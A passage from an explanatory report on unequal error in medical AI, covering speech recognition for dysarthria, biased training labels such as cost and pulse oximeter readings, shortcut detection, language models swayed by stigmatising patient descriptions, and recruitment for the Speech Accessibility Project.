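Most services transcribed speech with mild dysarthria about as well as typical speech, for which error rates are usually below 5%. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong, and the language models did no better than the conventional recognisers. The medical version of Deepgram's recogniser was slightly worse than the ordinary version for moderate dysarthria, probably because medical training teaches vocabulary and does little to help with recognising unclear sounds.

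GPT-4o made some errors because it responded to severely impaired English speech with text in another language. When Alsayegh and Masood instructed it to transcribe the English word for word, its error rate for severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9%. The same instructions did not consistently help the Gemini models and sometimes made them less accurate.

Error rates differed widely between people with the same severity label. Averaged over the eight services, the error rate was 49.3% for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 77.5% for another. The two speakers with mild dysarthria cannot represent everyone with that label, and Alsayegh and Masood took the labels from TORGO without a standard clinical assessment.

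Error rates may also be higher in ordinary use. The recordings came from a microphone worn on the head, which limits background noise. The test left out everything shorter than three words, including the "yes" and "no" answers of a typical medical interview. TORGO is public, so developers may have trained their systems on it. If they did, the systems would probably make more errors with new speakers whose dysarthria is equally severe.

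### Anxiety and depression

Groups can differ in their voices, in how often they have a condition and in how well a model detects it. In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) looked for all three differences in two small studies.

In one study, 30 native English speakers gave speeches and rated their own anxiety. The researchers trained a simple model to estimate these ratings from four voice features, including pitch and loudness, and tested it each time on a speaker it had not trained on.

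| Group | Speakers | Average self-rating | Model's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | 3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| African American men | 3 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| White women | 9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| White men | 6 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Hispanic women | 2 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| Hispanic men | 7 | 56.8 | 51.8 |

The model's error was largest for African American speakers, at 0.090 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.074 for Hispanic and 0.065 for White speakers. The model put every group between 50 and 52, which suggests that it had learned little about anxiety and was most wrong about the groups furthest from the average. African Americans were the smallest group, which could also explain their larger error, but the first explanation is simpler. More recordings of African American speakers would shift the average a little without making the four features more informative.

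The paper also gives a larger error for women (0.075) than for men (0.051). But its figures for the three groups of men average about 0.069 when weighted by number of recordings, so the difference between the sexes is probably much smaller than reported.

The second study used interviews with 107 people. On a questionnaire, 17 of the 44 women and 14 of the 63 men met the threshold for depression. A model that used 88 features of the voice flagged one woman and one man as depressed. Its balanced accuracy was 52.8% for women and 49.9% for men, too close to the 50% expected from guessing for a comparison between the sexes to mean much.

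Differences between men's and women's voices can mislead a model of this kind. The five features most closely related to depression, four of which measured pitch, were also among the 20 that differed most between men and women. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari therefore trained a second model to remove information about sex from the features while keeping information about depression. With the ten features most closely related to depression, balanced accuracy rose to 65.4% for women and 63.0% for men, and sensitivity was almost equal.

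That result came from the best of 13 versions that the team compared on the same 107 people, so it is probably optimistic. Before the transformation, some versions did better for men and others for women, depending on how many features they used. The data included 14 depressed men, so detecting one more of them would raise the sensitivity for men by seven percentage points. These studies therefore do not establish that voice models of depression or anxiety favour one sex or race. Larger studies often do not test for this. Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, note that researchers do not properly assess the fairness of predictive models in mental health.

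### Dementia

Speech analysis could help find dementia early, since people often have trouble with words before they are diagnosed. The potential benefit is large for Black older adults, who develop cognitive disorders more often and are less likely to have them detected, according to *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*.

The main public collection of dementia speech, DementiaBank, consists mostly of White participants, according to *SpeechDETECT*. The recordings used in *Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech* came with only the speakers' age, gender and cognitive scores, so researchers cannot use them to compare accuracy by race. DementiaBank has only begun to collect speech in languages other than English, and Alzheimer's disease is much more common among speakers in its best-known English recordings than in the general population.

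Other kinds of Alzheimer's data have the same gap. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* found that in nine of the 24 datasets it examined, more than 80% of participants were White. The researchers expect models to underdiagnose Black and Asian patients as a result. This is reasonable, because pauses and word choice also vary with dialect, schooling and first language, but it is still a prediction.

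Transcription errors can also distort a dementia test that works from a transcript. Hesitations and repeated words may be signs of cognitive decline, and speech recognisers often miss them. In the home nursing recordings, the general version of Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 65% for filler words such as "um" and 64% for repetitions. The study's results show a higher error rate on filler words for Black patients, but its discussion section reports the opposite.

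### Measuring errors in a medical note

Word error rate counts every word equally, which is its main weakness in medicine. Alsayegh and Masood point out that transcribing "medicine" as "medication" counts the same as transcribing it as "celebration". *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* describes a transcript with "upper left canine" where the dentist had said "upper right canine". A reader would have no reason to suspect the one wrong word, which could lead someone to treat the wrong tooth.

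Speech recognisers also have trouble with very short words. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that, in one set of results, recognisers missed more than 94% of the cues that mean "yes" or "no". These cues are a tiny fraction of the words in a visit, so a recogniser could miss nearly all of them, losing the patient's answers to a list of symptoms, and still have a low error rate.

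The measure also covers only the transcript. A scribe can work from a perfect transcript and still leave out an allergy or invent a test. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found products that recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly taken it back, an error that could occur even with a correct transcript.

Word error rate is easy to calculate, and anyone with the recordings can reproduce it. Alsayegh and Masood also calculated two scores of how well each transcript preserved the speaker's meaning. These largely duplicated the word error rate, except for some transcripts that had many wrong words but still conveyed the speaker's intention. The rate is therefore a fair way to compare recognisers on the same recordings, but it doesn't reliably show whether a note is safe.

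Error rates in scribes' notes depend on how the errors are counted. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. Their software flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained. About a quarter of the notes contained at least one remaining error, not counting invented names and dates, which a scribe with access to the patient's record could have got right. A stricter or looser filter would have changed that figure, so error rates for two groups of patients are comparable only if the errors are counted the same way for both.

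Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, propose regular audits of scribes, like the monitoring of medical devices after they go on sale. They argue that the risks are greatest for certain patients, including those with speech disorders or psychiatric illness. Auditors would collect medical speech that represents real patients and clinicians, use several measures of error instead of word error rate alone, and study what clinicians and patients need from the software. Koenecke, who led the 2020 comparison by race, told Axios that more data alone will not solve the problem and that testing has to continue across many kinds of speech.

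The speech collection is the hardest part to build. To compare patients with and without dysarthria, auditors would need recordings from many people at each level of severity, along with their consent and careful manual transcripts. Zolnoori and colleagues needed two research assistants and a reviewer to transcribe the ten home nursing visits, after finding that the commercial transcription services they considered had a word error rate of 14%.

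An audit would also need to cover how clinicians edit the scribe's drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow quoted by The Hospitalist, said that no current research examines notes after clinicians have edited them. Careful editing could remove a gap between groups, but it would take longer for patients whose drafts contain more errors. An audit could measure both the remaining gap and the extra time by keeping each draft, the signed note and the editing time, and comparing them by race, accent and speech impairment.

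## Unequal error from labels, measurements and shortcuts

More recordings of people with dysarthria should help a speech recogniser trained on few of them, but more data helps much less when the records are wrong about a group. If its records are wrong in this way, a hospital could have complete data on every Black patient in its city and still train a model that underestimates how ill they are.

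### Predicting costs instead of need

US health systems use software to select the patients with the most complex needs for extra help. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that one such program, which affected millions of people, gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were considerably healthier. The program was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care, which its developers treated as a measure of need. KQED's *New Study Finds Health Care Algorithm is Biased Against Black Patients* (2019) explains that Black patients have lower bills than equally healthy White patients, partly because they have more trouble getting care.

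In an invented example, each chronic illness leads to $3,000 of care a year for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients, who see doctors less often. The extra help goes to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, so a White patient qualifies with four illnesses and a Black patient needs six. This happens even if the model doesn't use race as an input, because past bills already reflect the lower spending. The model predicts costs correctly for both groups, so an accuracy test would show no performance gap. Adding a million Black patients to the training data would only make the $2,000 estimate more precise. If the developers changed the label to the number of illnesses and set the threshold at four, Black and White patients would qualify at the same level of illness.

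Obermeyer's *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions* reports that removing the bias would raise the figure for Black patients whom the software automatically selects from 17.7% to 46.5%. The Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* describes these as percentages of Black patients who received help. They make more sense as the Black share of everyone selected, since a programme for the most complex cases could hardly take nearly half of all Black patients.

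Obermeyer calls the mistake a "problem formulation error". Developers chose cost as the target because it was convenient, and the model predicted it as designed. He returned to the subject in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), which covers bias in patient management and how far the industry has come since his study.

### Treatment records as labels

Treatment records can similarly mislead a model, because they show what doctors did, which may differ from what patients needed. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) reviewed 41 studies from 2018 to 2023 that compared the care of male and female patients. Of the 29 studies of past records that adjusted for other differences between patients, 25 found a significant difference in treatment. Women were generally less likely to have invasive procedures or to get the recommended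 drugs.

The table gives some of the adjusted odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means women were less likely to get the treatment than comparable men.

| Treatment | Women's odds relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 0.66 |
| Procedure to open a narrowed heart artery | 0.60 |
| Statins from a cardiologist, commercial insurance | 0.69 |
| Liver transplant | 0.78 |
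| Clozapine for schizophrenia that resists other drugs | 0.66 |
| Drugs for dementia | 1.71 |
| 19 measures of diabetes care | 0.87 to 1.06, none significant |

Some of these differences may be justified. Veenhuizen and O'Malley say that the evidence cannot separate unfair treatment from patients' choices or sound clinical judgement. In one study, women with Parkinson's disease had about half the odds of men of being referred for brain surgery, but women who were referred were about as likely as men to have it. Those who did not have it were more likely than men to have chosen not to. The search terms included "sexism" and "gender bias", which probably favoured studies that had found a difference, so 25 out of 29 is a poor guide to how often treatment differs across medicine.

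These records become labels when developers train a model to predict a diagnosis or treatment. If 60 of 100 men with narrowed heart arteries have angiography, an odds ratio of 0.66 means that about 50 of 100 women with equally narrowed arteries do. If only angiography can confirm the disease, the records will contain 60 diagnoses among the men and 50 among the women, and everyone else will appear healthy. A model trained on those diagnoses will learn that women with these symptoms are less likely to be ill. The test data will have the same fault, so correctly flagging one of the 50 undiagnosed women will count as a false alarm.

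A model that learns to recommend angiography from past decisions copies the difference. It would give these men a score of 60% and these women 50%, so a threshold of 55% would send only the men for the test. Adding more records of women from the same hospitals would repeat the pattern. The review does not cover AI, but Sandle (2026) warns in *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* that connected health data could reproduce old inequalities.

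### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs less red light when it carries oxygen, so the device estimates the oxygen level from how much of each kind of light gets through. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared. To correct for this, the device uses only the part of the signal that rises and falls with each heartbeat, but the correction is imperfect, and the reading can be too high on darker skin.

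*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) compared 844 Black and 844 White intensive care patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Typical oxygen saturation, measured through a line in an artery, was 97.6% for the Black patients and 97.4% for the White patients. Typical pulse oximeter readings were 99% for the Black patients and 98% for the White patients, about 1.4 and 0.6 points above the arterial measurements. These figures summarise whole groups rather than pairs of readings taken at the same moment, and errors for individual patients could be much larger.

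If a Black patient's true oxygen saturation is 88% and the pulse oximeter reads 92%, an early warning system that uses the reading will underestimate the danger. If the model's labels are accurate, it can partly correct for this by learning from patients who later died that 92% is a worse sign in some people than in others. But the data must include something that distinguishes those people.

Developers can also use a reading as the label. If they define respiratory failure as any reading below 90%, the patient with a reading of 92% counts as healthy in both the training and the test data. The model then has no correct label to learn from, however many Black patients the dataset includes. Leo Anthony Celi of MIT, one of Velichkovska's co-authors, told Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, that models learn about "how we collect the data,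 who we collect it from" and which devices collect it.

The FDA warned in 2021 that pulse oximeters may be inaccurate on darker skin, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance on ensuring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones*. It proposed a remedy in January 2025 in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The FDA wants manufacturers to test devices on more people and to assess skin tone both by eye, on the Monk Skin Tone Scale, and by calculating an angle from a colour measurement. A device that has been shown to perform comparably across skin tones could then carry a prominent statement saying so.

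Van Alstin, in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, reported that a final version was due in 2025. In April 2026 the draft's page was still marked "Not for implementation", and in June FDA's general page, *Pulse Oximeters*, still described it as a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list of documents the agency planned to work on, also includes pulse oximeters under a new title. The draft's recommendations are not binding, and better devices would not correct the readings already stored in hospital archives.

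### When inferring race does harm

Removing the race field from a dataset does not stop a model from using race. In 2022, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues showed that diagnostic models could accurately predict patients' race from medical images. She told Lab Manager, in *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased*, that radiologists cannot detect race from a chest X-ray.

Models can also predict race from much simpler data, though less accurately. Velichkovska and colleagues trained models to tell Black from White patients using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best had an AUROC of 0.74, which still leaves many patients misclassified and is well below the roughly 0.94 that models reach on chest X-rays. With heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximeter readings alone, the AUROC was 0.72. It fell to 0.60 when they replaced the pulse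 oximeter readings with arterial ones, so much of the signal probably comes from the pulse oximeter. The number and timing of staff's measurements predicted race poorly (0.57).

A model that can infer race does not necessarily use it to predict disease. Training encourages the model to use race only if race helps to predict the label in the training data. Whether that causes harm depends on why race is linked to the label, and on whether the link holds where the hospital uses the model.

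Suppose developers train a model on X-rays from a specialist clinic, where most patients belong to group A and many are ill, and from a screening programme, where most belong to group B and few are ill. In the combined data, 30% of group A and 10% of group B have the disease. A certain shadow is four times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. The developers then sell the model to a hospital where 20% of each group is ill.

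| Patients with the shadow | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease in the combined training data | 63% | 31% |
| True chance of disease at the new hospital | 50% | 50% |

A model that infers the group and uses it will overestimate the risk for A and underestimate it for B at the new hospital. Testing it on more patients from the two original sites would not reveal the problem, because the model is accurate at those sites.

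If the difference in prevalence is real and holds at the new hospital, using group membership makes predictions more accurate. It can also help when the same measurement means different things in different groups, as with pulse oximeter readings. If the label is biased, using group membership does harm at every hospital. For example, a model that predicts cost and can infer race can predict Black patients' lower bills more precisely, and it will then underestimate their needs more consistently.

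### A tool for finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin cancer images from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic treated mostly high-risk patients, and one regularly placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate a certain camera or a ruler with cancer and do badly on phone photographs.

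Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built G-AUDIT, a tool for finding possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model for the task. They describe it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), since published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The tool scores every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, on utility and detectability. Utility is how closely the attribute is related to the label, and detectability is how well software can infer the attribute from the image, text or numbers. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

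The researchers tried it on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, which they labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

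Image size probably reflects which camera or clinic produced the picture, and software could still infer the original size after the researchers resized every image. They estimated that the AUROC of a model relying on a shortcut this useful could fall by about 0.2 in the worst case, when the shortcut is no longer linked to the label.

Software could infer skin colour moderately well, but skin colour did not help to predict cancer in this dataset, so a model is unlikely to use it as a shortcut. This is only weak reassurance for people with dark skin. The researchers left out images with missing attributes, and the archive behind the collection has no systematic record of skin type, so few dark-skinned patients may have remained. Even without this shortcut, a model can be less accurate on dark skin if it has learned too little about how cancer looks on it.

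Attributes unrelated to the patient can lead to unequal treatment. In clinical notes that researchers labelled for stigmatising language, the medical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex did in two of three tasks. But all the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so the errors of a model that relies on specialty can differ by sex and race. In data on 34,386 intensive care stays, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which partly reflect what staff chose to measure.

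G-AUDIT identifies possible problems, but developers still have to check whether a trained model uses the attribute. It also works only on recorded attributes, which usually rules out disability.

### Language models and altered patient descriptions

Researchers usually cannot retrain a large commercial language model on a different mix of data, so they give it the same case several times, changing one detail about the patient, and compare the answers.

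Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine models from American and Chinese companies on four invented cases: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. Clinical experts wrote a neutral version of each case. The team then added up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing vital signs or test results. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. They made 128 forms of each version by varying the patient's name, age, sex and race, except that every sickle cell patient was Black. The models chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 (most dismissive) to 100 (most comprehensive).

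All nine models chose less intensive treatment when the notes contained such language. One sentence caused a significant change, and more sentences caused a larger one. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's race, sex or age, as measured by Cramér's V, which rates association from 0 to 1. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment scores most, and the fibromyalgia case was the most affected, perhaps because no test result can confirm the patient's pain. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having them first rewrite the notes in neutral language helped less.

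Some of the altered phrases may have changed the facts as well as the tone. One patient "frequently overuses oxycodone", an opioid painkiller, while in the neutral version he sometimes needs more than the prescribed amount, which a doctor could reasonably read as a different fact. The scoring is also debatable, since the sickle cell case gives full marks to the largest opioid dose. But neither objection explains why replacing a word such as "reports" with "insists" should affect treatment.

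Velichkovska and colleagues cite a study in which Black patients were 2.5 times as likely as White patients to have a negative description in their records. A model that ignores stated race could still recommend less treatment for Black patients on average, because it responds to how doctors wrote about them.

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 language models 234 general questions in six fields, including health care. They then asked each question again about people with each of nine kinds of disability, such as impaired vision or a learning disorder. Another language model judged the answers for accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity, and two programs scored their tone. An answer counted as worse if it scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the general question.

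| Model | Judged worse in quality | More negative in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (lowest for quality) | 22.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.2% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (highest for quality) | 56.8% | 58.0% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because they leave out the answers that improved. If disability made no difference and scores varied at random, up to half of the answers would still score worse. For quality, three of the 21 models exceeded half. For tone, most of the percentages are a little above half, and words such as "impairment" could lower an answer's tone score without any prejudice in the answer. The paired questions also differ in content, since helping a child who cannot see with schoolwork is a different and often harder problem than helping children in general.

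Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with impaired vision, and Braille or screen readers for people with impaired hearing. Following this advice would waste time and money. Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors, but their tone was not reliably better.

These experiments can show unequal treatment because only the description changes between two versions of a case. They provide little evidence about any group's share of the training data. A model might respond to words of doubt because it learned from many records in which doctors doubted patients and then undertreated them. More such records would strengthen this response, whichever group they came from. The companies' later training, in which people rate a model's answers, could also have created or reduced the effect.

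A model that gives the same answer whatever the patient's stated race may still be less accurate for one race if the disease tends to look different between races.

### Choosing between more data and a new label

Developers who find a performance gap have to decide whether to recruit more patients or question the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method that helps them choose using less than 10% of a dataset.

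The method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it, separately for each group and label. It uses more and more patients and tracks how quickly the reconstruction error falls. It then estimates from the shape of that curve how many patients the network needs to learn the group's pattern. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a difference of 1 between two groups means that one needs twice as many patients as the other. Developers then make two comparisons.

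They first compare the groups under each available label. If AEq differs between Black and White patients whom a model classes as high-risk, the label may be picking out different kinds of people in the two groups, and developers should prefer the label with the smallest difference. Next, they compare AEq for the combined groups to AEq for each group alone. If the combined value is lower than both, the groups share a pattern, and developers should collect balanced data. If combining the groups makes learning harder, developers should collect data from the group with the higher value.

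The researchers tried the first comparison on the kind of data Obermeyer studied, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black. With total cost as the label, AEq for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47, meaning one group needed about 39% more patients than the other. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The method therefore favoured the label that better reflects need, using 3% of the available data.

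For chest X-rays, choosing extra training data in this way reduced the difference in AUROC between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the false negative rate fell by 0.19, or a third, which implies that it was still about 0.38. In a model that predicts deaths from a national health survey, the gap shrank by up to 0.08, or 80%. The researchers drew the extra patients from existing datasets and did not test recruiting new people, who might differ from those in the datasets.

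AEq measures how hard a group's records are to learn, not whether their labels are right. If a disease looks different in women, their AEq may differ from men's even when every diagnosis is correct, and developers could discard a good label. They could also keep a bad label if its errors are so regular that the network learns them easily.

The method also requires a better label to be available in the data. Even a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it will still be too low for people who have trouble seeing a doctor. For the women who never had angiography, the records may not show which of them had narrowed arteries. Developers would then need a new measurement, such as scans of a random sample of patients with the same symptoms, regardless of whether their doctors had ordered angiography.

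## Recruiting under-represented people when a dataset is designed

A model sometimes makes more errors for one group because it was trained on too few patients from that group. Hospital archives may not contain enough of them, so developers have to recruit volunteers. Recruitment works best while developers are still planning the dataset, because consent forms, equipment and labels are hard to change later. Most of the evidence on what recruitment achieves comes from speech recognition, where several teams have recorded people with impaired speech and measured the results.

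### Planning who takes part

A health system might want a model that finds eye disease in retinal photographs for all its patients with diabetes. If 5% of those patients use wheelchairs, the planners should aim for a dataset in which at least 5% of people do, counting wheelchair users the same way in both groups. Product teams can easily miss this step. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at a large software company. Some described features that nobody had tested with disabled people or designed with them in mind.

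A 5% share of a small dataset is only a handful of people, so the planners may need to oversample, which means recruiting a larger share of a group than its share of the population. They must then correct for this when they report overall accuracy. If wheelchair users are 14% of the recruits but 5% of the patients, each wheelchair user's result should count about a third as much as the result of someone who doesn't use a wheelchair.

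Recruitment targets do not help if people cannot take part. Some wheelchair users cannot get close enough to a retinal camera on a fixed table, so the clinic needs an adjustable table. People may also need transport, a plain-language consent form or a paid helper. The planners have to decide who will label the photographs and what other researchers may do with them.

### How many people a test needs

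The planners can calculate how many ill people they need to measure the model's sensitivity in one group. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual formula is

number of ill people = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90%, measured to within five percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or 139 people with the eye disease. If one in ten wheelchair users with diabetes has the disease, the planners need 1,390 of them to find 139 who have it. If they recruit patients at random and 5% use wheelchairs, they need 27,800 patients in all.

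| Expected sensitivity and margin | Ill people in the group | People in the group, at 10% prevalence | All recruits, if the group is 5% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, within 10 points | 35 | 350 | 7,000 |
| 90%, within 5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 27,800 |
| 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 49,200 |

The 80% row is often safer to plan with, because planners run the test when they suspect the model does worse for the group. Comparing two groups takes even more people. If planners measure each group's sensitivity to within five points, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is about seven points. Measuring the gap to within five points takes 277 ill people from each group.

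Oversampling wheelchair users makes the test affordable, because the planners could recruit 10,000 people (1,390 wheelchair users and 8,610 other patients) instead of 27,800. They could also recruit the 139 people with the disease directly from eye clinics. But patients at specialist clinics tend to have more advanced disease, so the model would look more sensitive than it would be in routine screening.

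Even very large studies can be too small for rare conditions. NIH's All of Us programme aims to enrol a million people in the United States and seeks out groups that earlier research left out. A group that makes up 5% of a million participants has 50,000 members. If one in 1,000 of them has a certain disease, the programme would include about 50 cases, far fewer than 139.

These numbers count people, not images or recordings, and cover only test data. Training data require additional people. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, tried many changes meant to improve a speech recogniser on 4,510 recordings from only 41 speakers. Many of the apparent gains were smaller than the uncertainty from having so few speakers, and those gains rarely held up on other people.

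### The Speech Accessibility Project

The Speech Accessibility Project has the largest collection of impaired speech that outside researchers can use. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*, Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain why they started the project. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest published error rates fell to a fifth of their 2008 level for typical speech, but only to a third for dysarthric speech. In that period, the largest English collection of dysarthric speech that researchers could share and use for standard tests held 22 hours from 16 people, while developers of ordinary speech recognisers had hundreds of hours from more than a thousand speakers.

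The *Speech Accessibility Project* planned to collect 600 recordings from each of 2,000 people in two years, according to TrialX's copy of its trial registration. It would start with people who have Parkinson's disease, then add people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke. The team recruited by diagnosis because people with a speech disorder rarely know its technical name.

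The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that recruiting was harder than expected because potential participants did not know about the project or did not trust it, and some associated research with bad experiences. The team therefore worked through nearly 15 organisations that already served these communities. Over three years, they introduced 4,500 people to the project and enrolled nearly 2,000. Their staff often acted as mentors who helped people start, solved problems and reminded them to keep recording.

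Participants record at home on their own devices. Before they start, a mentor checks their speech, internet connection, background noise and ability to manage the task, and trains a helper if they need one. People who cannot read the prompts can repeat them after a synthetic voice, and people who find open questions uncomfortable can read single words instead. Mentors ask participants to speak in the relaxed voice they use at home, because many people speak more clearly when they address a computer. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* lists a payment of $180 in gift codes for 600 recordings, with up to $90 more for a caregiver.

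During screening, the mentors turned away 463 of the first 746 people with Parkinson's disease who registered, because their speech sounded typical. This makes sense for a project about impaired speech, but the dataset can't be used to estimate how common speech impairment is among people with Parkinson's. The accessible options went unused at first, and all 253 people in the first release and its test set read prompts written for a tenth-grade reading level.

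The Speech Accessibility Project's current release has 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organisations use it (*Conduct research through the project*). *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 speech collections, including a version of this one with slightly more people, and counts the speakers by condition. The table shows its counts for the project alongside results from Nguyen and colleagues, who fine-tuned a public speech recogniser on the project's recordings. The error figures are the percentage of characters the software got wrong for 41 people whose speech it had not been trained on.

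| Condition | Speakers in the dataset | Error before fine-tuning | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 420 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| ALS | 311 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 240 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Down syndrome | 165 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Stroke | 97 | 20.6% | 8.6% |

Errors fell by 37% for people with Parkinson's disease, the largest group, and by 58% for people who had had a stroke, the smallest. A condition's share of the data did not determine how much recognition improved, perhaps because recordings from one condition help with another, or because the recogniser made more errors on stroke speech to begin with. Only four of the 41 test speakers had had a stroke, so the 58% figure is very uncertain.

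### Results on new speakers

Researchers have tested the value of the recordings several times, always on speakers they had kept out of training. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned a recogniser on the first release, and its word error rate on 42 new speakers with Parkinson's disease fell from 36.3% to 23.7%. Its error rate for typical speakers was 3.4%.

The project then ran an open competition, described in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), using about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The test set had no speakers or sentences from the training data. The best unmodified public recogniser had a word error rate of 17.82%, and the winning team reached 8.11%. Ten of the 22 teams did not beat the unmodified recogniser, even with access to the recordings.

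People with Parkinson's disease provided 73% of the training speech because the project had recruited only them for most of 2023. Even so, the five best systems had an average error rate of 10.1% on their speech, compared with 7.4% on speech from people with ALS. The unmodified recogniser had been about equally accurate for both groups.

The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) expanded its second competition, part of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, to include more varied speech and live transcription. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on about 950 hours of speech from over 1,100 people. Their best entry had a word error rate of 11.7% on the first hidden test, against 21.5% for the competition's baseline. Their live versions were almost as accurate and ran on ordinary computer processors with a delay of about a second. The 2025 winner had a lower error rate, but on a test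 that is not comparable. Only 13 of the 193 people in the second competition's two hidden tests had Parkinson's disease.

The gains were largest for people whose speech ordinary software recognises least accurately. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 new speakers by how many errors the recogniser Whisper made on their speech. On sentences that were not in the training data, fine-tuning cut another recogniser's character error rate from 2.4% to 1.9% for the easiest group and from 51.9% to 30.6% for the hardest. The hardest group's error rate was still too high for taking a medical history.

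Tests that reuse the training sentences exaggerate these gains. The same fine-tuned model got 2.6% of characters wrong when new speakers read sentences from its training data, and 6.4% when they said something new. Part of the difference arose because the repeated sentences were often short commands. Patients in a clinic will mostly say new things, so 6.4% is the better guide.

Describing a speaker's condition to a model does not appear to be a substitute for recruiting speakers with that condition. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ten models that accept both sound and text. Giving them a diagnosis or clinicians' ratings of the speech barely helped and often made the transcripts worse. Fine-tuning one of the models on the project's recordings cut its word error rate from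 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers kept out of training.

Companies have also used the recordings in products. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that Microsoft's speech recogniser became 18% to 60% more accurate, depending on the speaker's disability. Microsoft is one of the project's funders, and the announcement does not explain how accuracy was measured.

These comparisons differ from the chest X-ray experiments, in which changing the balance of the sexes often had little effect. The recognisers' original training data contained almost no impaired speech, which sounds very different from the speech they were trained on. In theory, a group's own data helps most under these conditions.

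### Learning from other speakers and from the same person

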